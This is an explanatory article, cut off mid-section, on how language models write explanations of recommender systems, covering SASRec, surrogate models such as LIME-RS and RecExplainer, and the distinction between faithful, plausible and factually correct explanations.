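# How language-model explanations of recommender systems are produced and tested

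## What it means to explain a recommendation

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person out of a catalogue too large to browse. Streaming services use one to choose the films on the first screen, and social networks use one to order the feed. Most such systems learn from records of what people clicked, bought or watched, and what they learn is stored as numbers that nobody can read as reasons. In recent years researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to put the reasons into plain sentences. These explanations usually read well, but it is much harder to establish whether they are true of the recommender, because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, including one it has no information about.

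The *target recommender* is the trained recommendation model whose behaviour somebody wants to understand, and the *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation. The explainer has no built-in access to the target recommender, so a researcher has to supply any information it has about that model.

### From a viewing history to a score

The core of a recommender is a scoring function, which takes a user and an item and returns a number. The system sorts the catalogue by that number and shows the top of the list. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, writes the score as ŷ(i | c) for item i in context c. The context can be just the user's identity, or it can also include the time, the place and everything the user picked before.

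Recommender systems usually learn from clicks, purchases and views, with little use of star ratings. Rendle treats these actions as weak evidence of liking, since somebody who watched a film probably had some interest in it. The films that person never watched are harder to interpret, because they include both films to avoid and films worth recommending next. One common training method adjusts the model until items a user picked score above items the user did not. That objective does not include genre, quality or mood. If people who watch one film also tend to watch another, watching the first will raise the score of the second, whatever the reason for the pattern.

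Most recommenders represent each user and each item as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The standard way to compare two embeddings is the dot product, which multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. With lists of length two, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a film at (0.5, 0.8) give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.61. Real lists are longer. The recommenders in *RecExplainer* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) use 192 or 256 numbers per user and per item. The positions have no labels. A high value in the third position might correspond to slow films, to films that one group of students happened to watch one winter, or to nothing we have a word for.

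The oldest version of the idea, matrix factorisation, simply stores one list for each user and one for each item. A two-tower model computes the lists instead. One network (the first tower) turns the information about a user into a user embedding z_u. A second network turns an item's features, such as a film's genre, actors, director and year, into an item embedding z_i. The score is their dot product:

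s(u, i) = z_u · z_i

This design is so common in large systems because the towers' outputs are combined only in that last step. As *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) points out, the operator can compute every item embedding in advance and then run a fast search for the nearest ones. The drawback is that the model has to fit everything it holds about a user into one list of numbers before any particular film enters the calculation.

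A sequential recommender also uses the order of the history. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, built the best-known one, SASRec, from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm* (2025), it became the field's default starting point. SASRec takes the most recent items in the history (up to 200 on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings), looks up the embedding of each, and adds a second list of numbers that encodes its place in the sequence. Then comes self-attention. For each place in the sequence the model computes a weight for the item there and for every earlier one, and forms the weighted sum of their embeddings:

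Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the same embeddings, d is the length of an embedding, and softmax turns raw numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A small network processes each result, and the whole block runs a second time on its own output. The final output at the last position is the user embedding, and its dot product with an item's embedding is that item's score. SASRec stores nothing else about the user. Kang and McAuley tried adding a separate user embedding and found no gain. Lei and colleagues therefore treat SASRec as a two-tower model and use it as their target recommender.

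Kang and McAuley tested how much of a user's history SASRec uses by removing parts of the model and measuring the effect on NDCG@10, a ranking score that is higher when the item the user chose next is nearer the top of the list. On MovieLens-1M, the full model scored 0.5905. The score fell to 0.4830 without the attention blocks, when only the last film counted, but only to 0.5772 without information about the films' order. So the earlier films matter a good deal, and an explanation that mentions only the latest one will often leave out something important.

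In a stripped-down SASRec, we can read off how much each past film added to a score. Kang and McAuley show that with one attention layer, equal weights, no information about order, no small network and separate embeddings for past and candidate items, the model reduces to an older one called FISM, which scores a candidate by averaging dot products, one for each past item. In the full model, however, the weight on one film depends on which others are present, and the second block mixes lists that the first has already mixed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against accepting any part of a model as self-explanatory without a test, and gives attention as an example of a part that seemed to explain a model until later work put that in doubt.

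Publishing a recommender's source code does not make its recommendations easy to explain. In January 2026 the social network X released the source code of the recommender behind its "For You" feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code sets out the arithmetic, but the reason one post reached one person lies in the learned numbers the arithmetic uses.

### Who wants the reasons

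A person who is recommended a film mostly wants to know whether it is worth watching, and perhaps how to get fewer recommendations like it. A developer wants to know what the model is doing, especially when its behavior makes little sense. Lei and colleagues list finding bugs, detecting bias and getting ideas for improvement among the uses of explanation. In their survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between user-centric explanations, which give a person the reason for an item, and model-centric ones, which serve diagnosis, debugging and decisions about how far to trust the system.

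Auditors and regulators need to understand the recommender system as a whole, and European Union law entitles them to information about it. The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors all relevant data. On request, these platforms must also explain to regulators the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Users are entitled to less detail, but platforms must set out the recommender's main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Both explanations cover the whole system, whereas those written by language models mostly concern one user and one item. A true account of one case can still give a false idea of the system. For example, an auditor cannot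 learn whether a platform steers teenagers towards gambling videos from an accurate one-sentence explanation of a single recommendation.

Explanations also involve a conflict of interest, because a sentence that makes a film attractive benefits the platform whether or not it reflects how the film got onto the list. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, observe that system owners, developers and the suppliers of items can all have reasons to persuade. But a developer looking for a bug needs the real reason for a recommendation, even if it is awkward or unappealing.

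### Faithful, plausible and factually correct

Maes and colleagues distinguish explanations that contain factual errors from those that misrepresent how the system works. In one example, *The Bourne Identity* is recommended by a collaborative filter, which uses patterns across many users' choices and has no data on plots. The explainer writes that the film was recommended because it is an action film with a spy hero, like the James Bond films the user enjoyed. This describes the films accurately but misrepresents how the recommender chose. A better explanation would be that people who liked the Bond films also liked this one. In their example of a factual error, the recommender does use the content of films, but the explainer justifies the choice by claiming that *The Bourne Identity*, like *Casino Royale*, is set in Paris.

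An explanation is *factually correct* if its statements about the item and the user's history are true, whether or not those facts influenced the recommender. It is *faithful* if it states what led the target recommender to its output. Maes and colleagues add that a faithful explanation may leave out what is not essential. An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg made the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility standard in research on language systems. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful omits some of what the model did.

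*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default, and that most evaluations of these explanations measure little besides plausibility. There is even less reason to expect faithfulness when a language model explains a different model. Maes and colleagues cite an online experiment by Danry and co-workers in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could persuade people more than honest ones.

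### Five films

An invented example helps distinguish the three properties. A user has watched five films, and the target recommender scores a 1990s comedy the user hasn't seen. The comedy has a base score of 0.20, and each film in the user's history adds a fixed amount to it.

| In the history | Kind of film | Contribution to the new comedy's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1990s comedy | 0.05 |
| B | 1990s comedy | 0.05 |
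| C | 1970s thriller | 0.40 |
| D | 1970s thriller | 0.30 |
| E | 2000s drama | 0 |

The total is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0 = 1.00. A film needs a score of at least 0.45 to stay in the list, so the comedy stays by a wide margin. The arithmetic is as simple as in FISM, and simpler in one respect, because each contribution stays the same whatever else is in the history, which would not be true in a real SASRec.

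"Because you like 1990s comedies" is plausible but unfaithful. The new film is a 1990s comedy and the user has watched two, A and B, but they account for only 0.10 of the 0.80 that the history adds. "Because you watched 1970s thrillers" sounds odd but is faithful, because other users' viewing links the two thrillers, C and D, to this comedy, and they supply 0.70 of the 0.80. Naming C alone would still be faithful, but less so, because C supplies 0.40. Real systems produce similar wording. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports explanations such as "(Because you watched) comedy and drama films from 1990s".

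With other endings, the same sentence can have any one of the three properties and lack the other two.

| "This film is on your list because you ..." | Plausible | Factually correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "like 1990s comedies" | yes | yes | no |
| "watched 1970s thrillers" | no | yes | yes |
| "watched five 1990s comedies" | yes | no | no |
| "watched a 2000s drama" | no | yes | no |
| "watched C and D, two 1960s thrillers" | no | no | yes |

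The ending in the last row is faithful because it identifies the two films that drove the recommendation, even though it gets their decade wrong. A strict reader might refuse to call anything faithful that contains a mistake, but judging faithfulness and factual accuracy separately is more useful in practice, because different errors need different repairs. Checking the catalogue would correct the decade, but it wouldn't reveal that the comedies hardly affected the recommendation.

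A developer who believes the first row will think the recommender has detected a taste for comedies, and will not examine the link between the thrillers and the new film. That link might be a real pattern in what people watch, or it might be an accident of the data, such as a promotion that once showed the three films side by side.

### Four things to check an explanation against

The contributions in a real recommender can't be read directly, as they can in the invented case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxy measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. What a check can find depends on what it compares the explanation with.

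An explanation can be compared with the recommender's outputs, meaning its scores and lists. A researcher can train a surrogate, a second model that gives the same outputs, and treat the surrogate's explanations as explanations of the original. Another option is to look for a counterfactual set, a set of past interactions whose removal pushes the recommended item out of the top of the list. An explanation can also be compared with the recommender's internals, by checking whether the text matches the information in the embeddings. Both kinds of comparison help test whether an explanation is faithful, but neither directly shows why the recommender chose an item.

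Facts about items and users are easier to get. Someone with only the catalogue and the viewing log can reject "five 1990s comedies" and "1960s thrillers", but would also accept "a 2000s drama", which had no effect on the score.

The remaining evidence is whether readers find the explanation convincing and what they do after reading it. By this standard, "1990s comedies" would probably do best. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. If people perform better when they use an explanation, that is also little evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would quickly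 learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

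## Training a language model to imitate the recommender

Researchers built surrogates, models trained to copy a recommender's outputs, long before language models could write explanations. Most of these surrogates were small enough to understand quickly, but small models often copy a complicated recommender badly. Language models were supposed to copy such recommenders more accurately.

### Small surrogates

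LIME, the best-known method, fits a small surrogate to one prediction at a time. It treats the recommender as a function f that anyone can call but nobody can open. Take one user and one film, together called x. LIME gathers other cases x′, records the recommender's score for each, and fits a simple model e to those scores. The simple model uses features a person can read, such as genres, so each case x′ also has a readable version z′. LIME picks the e that makes this quantity smallest:

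Σ π(x′) · (f(x′) − e(z′))² + Ω(e), with π(x′) = exp(−D(x, x′)² / σ²)

The squared term is the gap between the recommender's score and the simple model's score for one case. D is the distance between that case and x, so π gives nearby cases more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight decreases with distance. Ω(e) is a penalty for complexity. When e is linear, its weights are the explanation, such as how much science fiction and romance each contribute to the score.

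LIME-RS adapts LIME to recommenders. LIME normally creates its extra cases by altering x, which for films can produce nonsense, such as a copy of *The Matrix* labelled as a western. LIME-RS avoids this by using only real films. It draws popular films more often, however, and these may not be close to the film being explained.

In *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) ran LIME-RS ten times on each user's top recommendation, with different random draws each time. They used three film datasets and two recommenders. Attribute Item-kNN combines film genres with patterns across users, while VSM (vector space model) matches users to films by genre. The table shows how often the ten runs agreed on the most important genre, and how often the film did not belong to that genre.

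| Recommender | Dataset | Runs that agree on the top genre | Top genre not one of the film's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute Item-kNN | MovieLens-1M | 91% | 28% |
| Attribute Item-kNN | MovieLens Small | 88% | 24% |
| Attribute Item-kNN | Yahoo! Movies | 92% | 36% |
| VSM | MovieLens-1M | 89% | 54% |
| VSM | MovieLens Small | 95% | 44% |
| VSM | Yahoo! Movies | 97% | 10% |

So LIME-RS can be very consistent and still wrong. How far a developer can rely on it depends on the recommender and the data, and Anelli and colleagues advise against applying it directly. But the two recommenders they tested performed poorly. On MovieLens-1M, they scored 0.023 and 0.017 on a ranking measure, while a plain list of the most popular films scored 0.085. A surrogate can't reveal much about users' personal tastes when the recommender has hardly captured them. The genre check also tests only whether explanations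 are factually correct, not whether they are faithful to the recommender.

Cahlik and colleagues' test of LIME-RS on a neural recommender comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They used LIME-RS to choose which films to remove from a user's history so that the top recommendation would drop out of the top five. It succeeded within 50 removals in 84% of cases and needed 18.5 removals on average. ACCENT, which estimates how much each past choice influenced the recommendation, succeeded in 99% of cases and needed 10.4. Even a simple similarity rule, which compares films by who watched them and ignores how the recommender computes its scores, did better than LIME-RS, succeeding in 95% of cases with an average of 16.4 removals.

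A linear model is easy to read because it has few parts, but it has too few to imitate a network like SASRec, where the weight on one film depends on which others are present. Adding parts improves the fit but makes the surrogate harder to read. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows the same trade-off in medicine. A language model queried 32 medical prediction models and wrote a formula to imitate each. Its formulas missed the models' log-odds (a rescaled probability) by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's formulas. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and few doctors would accept a formula that long as an explanation.

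Lei and colleagues proposed to escape the trade-off by using a language model as the surrogate. It is large enough to copy a complicated recommender and can give reasons in sentences, so it doesn't need to be simple. Lian, Lei and colleagues (2024) make the same case in *RecAI*, a paper on the software toolkit that includes the system. However, the weights that produce a language model's output are as unreadable as the recommender's, so they can't serve as the explanation, as they do in a linear surrogate. The explanation is instead another output of the model.

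### RecExplainer's six training tasks

Lei and colleagues released RecExplainer in 2023 and presented it at the KDD conference in 2024. They trained the target recommender, SASRec, on users' real choices and froze it. They then fine-tuned a language model on six kinds of questions and answers.

| Task | What the prompt contains | The answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Next item | a user's history | the item SASRec ranks first |
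| 2. Ranking | a history and five random items | the same five items in SASRec's order |
| 3. Yes or no | a history and one item | "yes" if SASRec's score is high, "no" if it is low |
| 4. Item knowledge | one item | its description, tags, brand or related items |
| 5. General conversation | a question somebody put to ChatGPT | ChatGPT's reply |
| 6. History reconstruction | a user embedding | the titles in that user's history, or a summary of the user's tastes by GPT-4 |

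The answers in Tasks 1 to 3 come from SASRec rather than the users. If a customer went on to buy a racing game but SASRec had ranked a controller first, the language model learns to answer with the controller. A surrogate must be trained this way because a language model trained on the customers' own choices would become a second recommender with its own mistakes. Task 4 fills gaps in the language model's knowledge of the catalogue. It also conveys some information about SASRec, since the "related items" are those with the most similar SASRec embeddings. Task 5 is meant to preserve the language model's general abilities, which it will need for writing explanations and which fine-tuning on narrow tasks tends to erode.

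None of the six tasks has an explanation of a recommendation as its answer. Only after training do Lei and colleagues ask the model whether it would recommend a given item to a given user, and why. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer the first question, but for the second it has to rely on its general ability to reason and write, plus whatever the fine-tuning happened to change. They hypothesize that a language model that matches the target's predictions well enough has also imitated its "execution logic" and can therefore explain it. They could hardly have trained the model on true explanations, since nobody has a record of why SASRec makes its recommendations.

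### Titles, embeddings or both

RecExplainer comes in three variants, which differ in how the prompt represents users and items.

*Behaviour alignment* uses text only. The prompt lists the titles in the user's history, and the model trains on Tasks 1 to 5. The surrogate and the target therefore have different information. SASRec, the target, receives an arbitrary number for each item instead of its title, so it can link two Xbox 360 games only if the same people bought both. The language model can link them from the titles alone.

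*Intention alignment* replaces the titles with SASRec's embeddings. A language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, typically about 4,096 of them, many more than in a SASRec embedding. A small network converts the user embedding e_u into a list of the right length:

ẽ_u = GELU(e_u W₁ + b) W₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and b is a learned list. Multiplying e_u by W₁ gives weighted mixtures of its entries, and adding b shifts them. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Without it, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the network could only stretch and rotate the embedding. W₂ then mixes the results into ẽ_u, a list as long as a token's embedding. The prompt contains ẽ_u in place of the titles, as if it were a single word. Item embeddings go through a network of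 the same form with its own learned numbers.

Lei and colleagues took the idea from models that describe pictures, in which a network converts an image into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. Because a single list now represents the entire history, they added Task 6, which trains the model to recover the history from that list.

*Hybrid alignment* puts titles and embeddings in the same prompt and trains on prompts of all three kinds. Newer systems have kept this layout. *Every Preference Has Its Strength* (2026) describes a prompt with titles, ratings and embeddings that pass through the same kind of two-layer GELU network. *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2026) adds written reasoning to the embeddings. In both, however, the language model makes the recommendation itself instead of imitating another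 recommender.

### How closely the copies agree

The language model was Vicuna-v1.3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and it was compared with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Both are far weaker than today's models, so the results show what a small language model could learn from a recommender in 2023, and current models may be able to learn more.

The catalogues were small too. Lei and colleagues used three public datasets, covering video games and films sold on Amazon and games on the Steam store. To save on training costs, they kept only the most frequent items and a random subset of users. That left 1,864 video games, 1,170 films and 986 Steam games, with between 2,493 and 3,901 users per dataset. This removed the rare items, on which a recommender has the least data.

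They measured agreement in four ways:

- The *hit ratio at 5* is the share of test users for whom SASRec's first choice is among the surrogate's five suggestions. Only an exact match of the title counts.
- *NDCG at 5* also takes account of position. In the next-item task, a match in place r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth. In the ranking task it compares the surrogate's order of five items with SASRec's.
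- *Classification accuracy* is the share of correct answers to the yes-or-no question.
- *History coverage* is the share of a user's past items that the surrogate can name from the user embedding.

The results on Video Games were as follows.

| Model | Hit ratio at 5 | NDCG at 5, ranking | Accuracy | History coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.008 | 0.668 | – | – |
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | 0.111 | 0.649 | 0.634 | – |
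| Distilled SASRec | 0.674 | 0.876 | 0.777 | – |
| RecExplainer, behaviour | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.837 | – |
| RecExplainer, intention | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.939 | 0.116 |
| RecExplainer, hybrid | 0.806 | 0.846 | 0.919 | 0.133 |

Training clearly helped, but the hit ratio exaggerates the trained models' lead over GPT-4. The prompt for the hit-ratio task lists the user's history but not the catalogue, so GPT-4 had to guess the exact title of one game out of 1,864 without knowing which games were candidates. On the yes-or-no question, which doesn't require knowing the catalogue, GPT-4 scored 0.634, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the three trained variants still scored well above GPT-4.

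The distilled SASRec is a second SASRec that Lei and colleagues trained to reproduce the target's scores. On Steam, two of the three RecExplainer variants came within a few points of it, and the intention variant came within about one (a hit ratio of 0.962 against 0.975). The distilled SASRec is as opaque as the original despite its high hit ratio, so the hit ratio does not measure whether one model can explain another.

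The ranking results are weaker than they look, because randomly shuffling five items already scores about 0.61. On the Amazon films, the behaviour variant scored 0.703, while sorting the five by popularity scored 0.704. However, the same variant included SASRec's first choice in its five suggestions for 81% of users. It seems to have learned much more about which films SASRec tends to put at the top than about how SASRec orders the rest.

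The variants with access to embeddings did better than the one with titles alone on every dataset and measure. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) similarly found that language models recommend poorly from text alone and much better when given a recommender's embeddings. Patterns in who bought what are apparently hard to recover from titles.

Two features of the design make the agreement easier to achieve. First, the yes-or-no test takes its "yes" items from SASRec's top 20% and its "no" items from the bottom 50%, and leaves out the 30% in between. An accuracy of 0.939 therefore means that the surrogate can distinguish games SASRec scores highly from games it scores low. The test doesn't measure whether the surrogate can distinguish games that make a shopper's list from games that just miss it, because the top 20% of 1,864 games is about 370 games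 and a shopper sees perhaps five or ten. Second, the sample counts imply that each test history is a training history with one more item at the end.

History coverage was low on every dataset, from 0.066 on Steam to 0.146 on the Amazon films. Video Games users have about eight recorded purchases each, so the surrogate could name roughly one of them from the embedding. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the embedding, which loses detail when it compresses the history. The language model may also have failed to extract detail that the embedding kept. Either way, low coverage is a problem when the intention variant is used to explain recommendations, because its prompt contains no titles and people expect an explanation to refer to things they bought.

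### Explainers that do not imitate

Many researchers have chosen not to train a language model to imitate the recommender. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *DRE* that fine-tuning a language model on recommendation tasks harms its writing and still cannot guarantee that it agrees with the recommender. If the language model would have picked a different item, its explanation may not fit the item the user sees.

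Their system uses a ready-made language model without any further training. The model receives the user's purchases, the item the recommender chose, and other customers' reviews of all these items. In response to three successive prompts, it condenses the recommended item's description and reviews into a profile, picks out the features each past purchase shares with that item, and writes a reason to recommend it.

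DRE always agrees with the recommender because the prompt contains the recommender's answer. Nothing else in the prompt comes from the recommender, so if two recommenders chose the same kettle for the same customer, one because of its brand and the other because of what other customers bought, DRE would give both the same explanation. DRE also looks only for similarities, so in the five-film example it would most likely write about the two comedies, even though the invented user's 1970s thrillers had raised the score of a 1990s comedy.

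Gao and colleagues report that DRE's explanations mentioned more of the points in the customer's own review than RecExplainer's did, scoring 0.771 to 0.606 on home and kitchen products. This test measures how well an explainer predicts what the customer cared about, which is useful to a shop, but it doesn't measure how well the explainer identifies why the recommender suggested the product.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also separate recommending from explaining. In their system, LLMXRec, any recommender can pick the item, and a language model then explains the choice. They fine-tune the language model to make its explanations controllable and fluent, not to reproduce the recommender's choices.

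*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) gives the language model embeddings from LightGCN, a network that repeatedly updates each user's embedding from the items that user chose, and each item's from the users who chose it. An adapter converts these embeddings to the language model's format. XRec inserts them into every layer of the language model as well as the prompt, because a single token's influence fades as the prompt gets longer. Training changes only the adapter, not the language model.

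XRec's adapter learns from explanations that another language model extracted from customers' reviews. XRec therefore learns to explain why a customer liked something, as judged from the customer's later review. Its embeddings come from LightGCN, regardless of which recommender made the recommendation.

Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, consider this independence from the recommender XRec's biggest limitation. They expect it to matter most when a recommender makes an odd choice, which is also when people most want an explanation. However, they found that the embeddings do affect the text. When they replaced the embeddings with fixed random ones and retrained the adapter, a score for similarity to the reference explanations fell from 67.1 to 57.3 on Amazon books, though they ran that variant on only 300 test cases. Part of the effect was stylistic, since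 explanations written with the embeddings tended to open with phrases such as "The user would enjoy". They could not confirm that XRec consistently beats older methods.

Most later systems have used newer language models as teachers. *Sequence-aware Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang, Teng and Gao, 2026) describes a successor to XRec that takes its embeddings from SASRec, which accounts for the order of a user's history. Its language model is still LLaMA2-7B, from 2023, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations it learns from. For a restaurant, these include a plausible intention, such as looking for a family-friendly place nearby, so the model learns to reproduce Claude's guess about the customer even though its input comes from SASRec. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes an industrial explainer trained first on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning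 model, and then on its own outputs after people or a language-model judge had filtered them. It writes its explanations in advance for pairs of an interest and an item, and does not use the recommender's score for a particular user at that stage.

Two other projects use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) trains the explainer separately from the recommender, so that improving the explanations cannot make the rankings worse. RecPIE, the system in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), instead feeds the explanations back into the recommender and rewards those that improve the recommender's predictions. The explanation is then one of the causes of the recommendation, but it could still misstate the others, because the reward is for usefulness rather than accuracy.

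*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) lists RecExplainer among the language-model explainers and argues that most of them optimise surface properties such as plausibility and relevance to the item. This criticism is fair for systems that learn from reviews or from another model's prose, but it seems too harsh for RecExplainer, whose training rewards agreement with the target recommender and does not optimise the wording of its explanations.

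### The same output for a different reason

Training RecExplainer on a different recommender will change its answers, which is not true of DRE or XRec. But its agreement with the recommender only shows that their outputs match, and two models can give the same output for different reasons.

In the five-film example, the new comedy needs a score of 0.45 to stay on the list, and the target gives it 1.00. Thrillers C and D contribute 0.70 of that, and the 1990s comedies A and B only 0.10. A surrogate that scores by genre could start from the same base score of 0.20 but add 0.40 for each 1990s comedy in the history and nothing for any other film. It would also give the new comedy 1.00 and keep it on the list. An accurate explanation of the surrogate would be "because you like 1990s comedies", but that would be false for the target.

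| History | Target's score | Surrogate's score | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five films | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| without A | 0.95 | 0.60 | yes |
| without C | 0.60 | 1.00 | yes |
| without A and B | 0.90 | 0.20 | no |
| without C and D | 0.30 | 1.00 | no |

Removing any single film leaves the two models' decisions the same. Of the ten possible pairs of films, only the two comedies and the two thrillers make the models disagree when removed. Across the 16 histories (the full one, five with one film missing and ten with two missing), the surrogate agrees with the target 14 times, or 88%. That is better than the behaviour variant's accuracy on Video Games, even though the surrogate attributes its decisions entirely to the wrong films. Comparing scores would reveal the difference after removing only film A (0.95 against 0.60), but RecExplainer gives titles and yes-or-no answers, not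 scores.

Unaltered histories could also distinguish the two models if they came from people who had watched the comedies but not the thrillers, or the reverse. But if most people who watched A and B also watched C and D, the log will contain few such histories, and agreement on the log will stay high. A language model is also quite likely to learn the genre rule, because it already associates films by genre from pretraining, and in the behaviour variant titles are the only information it gets about the films.

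Lei and colleagues report no test on altered histories, but one of their examples shows that a model can predict the recommender's output correctly and still invent the reason. A customer had bought an Xbox One charging kit, two adapters and a Wii U console. SASRec did not recommend *Far Cry 2* for the Xbox 360, and all three variants of RecExplainer correctly predicted this. The behaviour variant explained that the customer preferred accessories and hardware and owned no Xbox 360 games. The intention variant cited a Logitech keyboard and a Wii U controller that the customer had never bought. Such inventions help explain why the intention variant got the lowest ratings for its explanations, even though it was the best at predicting SASRec's first choice on two of the three datasets.

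The behaviour variant's answer is more sensible, but nobody checked it against SASRec either. One could test it by replacing the accessories with games, or by adding an Xbox 360 game to the history, and seeing whether SASRec ranked *Far Cry 2* higher.

In another example, Lei and colleagues asked the hybrid variant twice why a customer would like a PlayStation 3 role-playing game, once with a request to focus on consoles and once on genres. They count it as an advantage that the model adjusted its explanation each time, and it may be one for shoppers. But developers have reason to be cautious, because the explanation changed with the instruction while SASRec's calculation stayed the same, and SASRec has no data on consoles or genres. Both explanations could still be fair summaries of patterns in what people buy.

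Low agreement is still a good reason to reject a surrogate, because a surrogate that gives a different output from the target cannot explain that output. Agreement on enough altered histories would also begin to narrow down the reasons for the target's decisions. The five films can be combined into 32 different histories, and no surrogate could match the target on all of them while relying only on the comedies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to define faithfulness, saying that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. LIME works on the same principle, since it fits its surrogate to cases similar to the one being explained. RecExplainer's surrogate is far more capable, but it learned from the histories that happened to be in the log.

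Even a surrogate that passed such a test might give a reason that was not the actual basis for its prediction. Lei and colleagues looked for a link between RecExplainer's explanations and SASRec, the target model. They trained one model to predict SASRec's score from an explanation and another to distinguish RecExplainer's explanations from those of untrained models. Neither test involves changing the user's history.

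In *RobustExplain*, Zhang and Friedman (2026) added the kind of noise found in real logs, such as accidental clicks, to users' histories and measured how much the explanations of four language models changed. The models, which had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, were only moderately stable, and the larger ones were up to 8% more stable. But stability is not always desirable, because a faithful explanation should change if the film responsible for a recommendation is removed from the history.

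*CALMRec* (2026) describes a recommender that applies the test before the language model writes anything. For each piece of evidence e from the history h, it computes how far the score of item i falls when that piece is gone:

Δ_e(i) = F(h, i) − F(h without e, i)

F is the recommender's own scoring function, so the calculation needs no surrogate. Only evidence whose Δ exceeds a threshold ε may enter the prompt, and the system discards any explanation if removing the evidence it cites does not lower the score. In the five-film example, with ε at 0.10, the prompt would contain the thrillers C and D but neither comedy.

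## Describing the recommender's internal representations in words

A surrogate can match a recommender's outputs while computing them differently, so some researchers study the numbers inside the recommender instead. A two-tower model such as SASRec encodes everything it has about a user in one embedding, so a description of that embedding is at least about the recommender itself. One approach trains a language model to take a whole embedding as input and describe the user or item it represents. Another breaks embeddings into simpler parts and uses a language model to name each part.

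### Reading a whole embedding

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's Embedding Language Model (ELM). As in RecExplainer's intention alignment, a small network (the adapter) lets the language model receive an embedding in place of a title. ELM learns to write about whatever the embedding represents rather than to predict recommendations.

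The training data combined MovieLens 25M, which has 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users, with texts written by a larger language model, PaLM 2-L. Given a film's title, PaLM 2-L carried out 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review or inventing a funnier version. ELM, built on a smaller PaLM 2 model, learned to give the same answers from the film's embedding. For each user, the researchers picked five films the user had rated highly and five rated poorly, and PaLM 2-L wrote ten bullet points describing a person with those tastes. A second ELM learned to write that profile from the user's embedding alone.

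Tennenholtz and colleagues had to train in two stages, first the adapter with the language model frozen, and then both together. In a toy test, the model had to answer "one" to the embedding (1, 0) and "two" to (0, 1). When they trained everything at once, the model still gave the same answer to both after 100,000 steps. With two stages, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

The user embeddings came from matrix factorisation of the ratings, so they are a recommender's internal representations. The film embeddings came from a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, applied to plot descriptions and reviews. When ELM summarises a plot from a film embedding, it is recovering text from encoded text. The film tasks therefore test whether a language model can interpret embeddings at all, and only the user profiles test whether it can describe what a recommender has learned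 from users' behaviour.

### Semantic and behavioural consistency

The first test of ELM's writing, *semantic consistency*, encodes the text again and compares the result with the original embedding:

SC(o, w) = d(P(o), w)

Here w is the embedding, o is the text that ELM wrote from it, P is the text encoder, and d is a measure of distance or similarity. Tennenholtz and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a higher score is better. For films, they could compare the encoded text directly with the original embedding. For users, they compared the encodings of ELM's profile and PaLM 2-L's profile, because a text encoder can't produce the kind of embedding that matrix factorisation makes.

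*Behavioural consistency* measures whether the text is good enough to predict preferences:

BC(o, u) = RankingScore(R, ρ(o))

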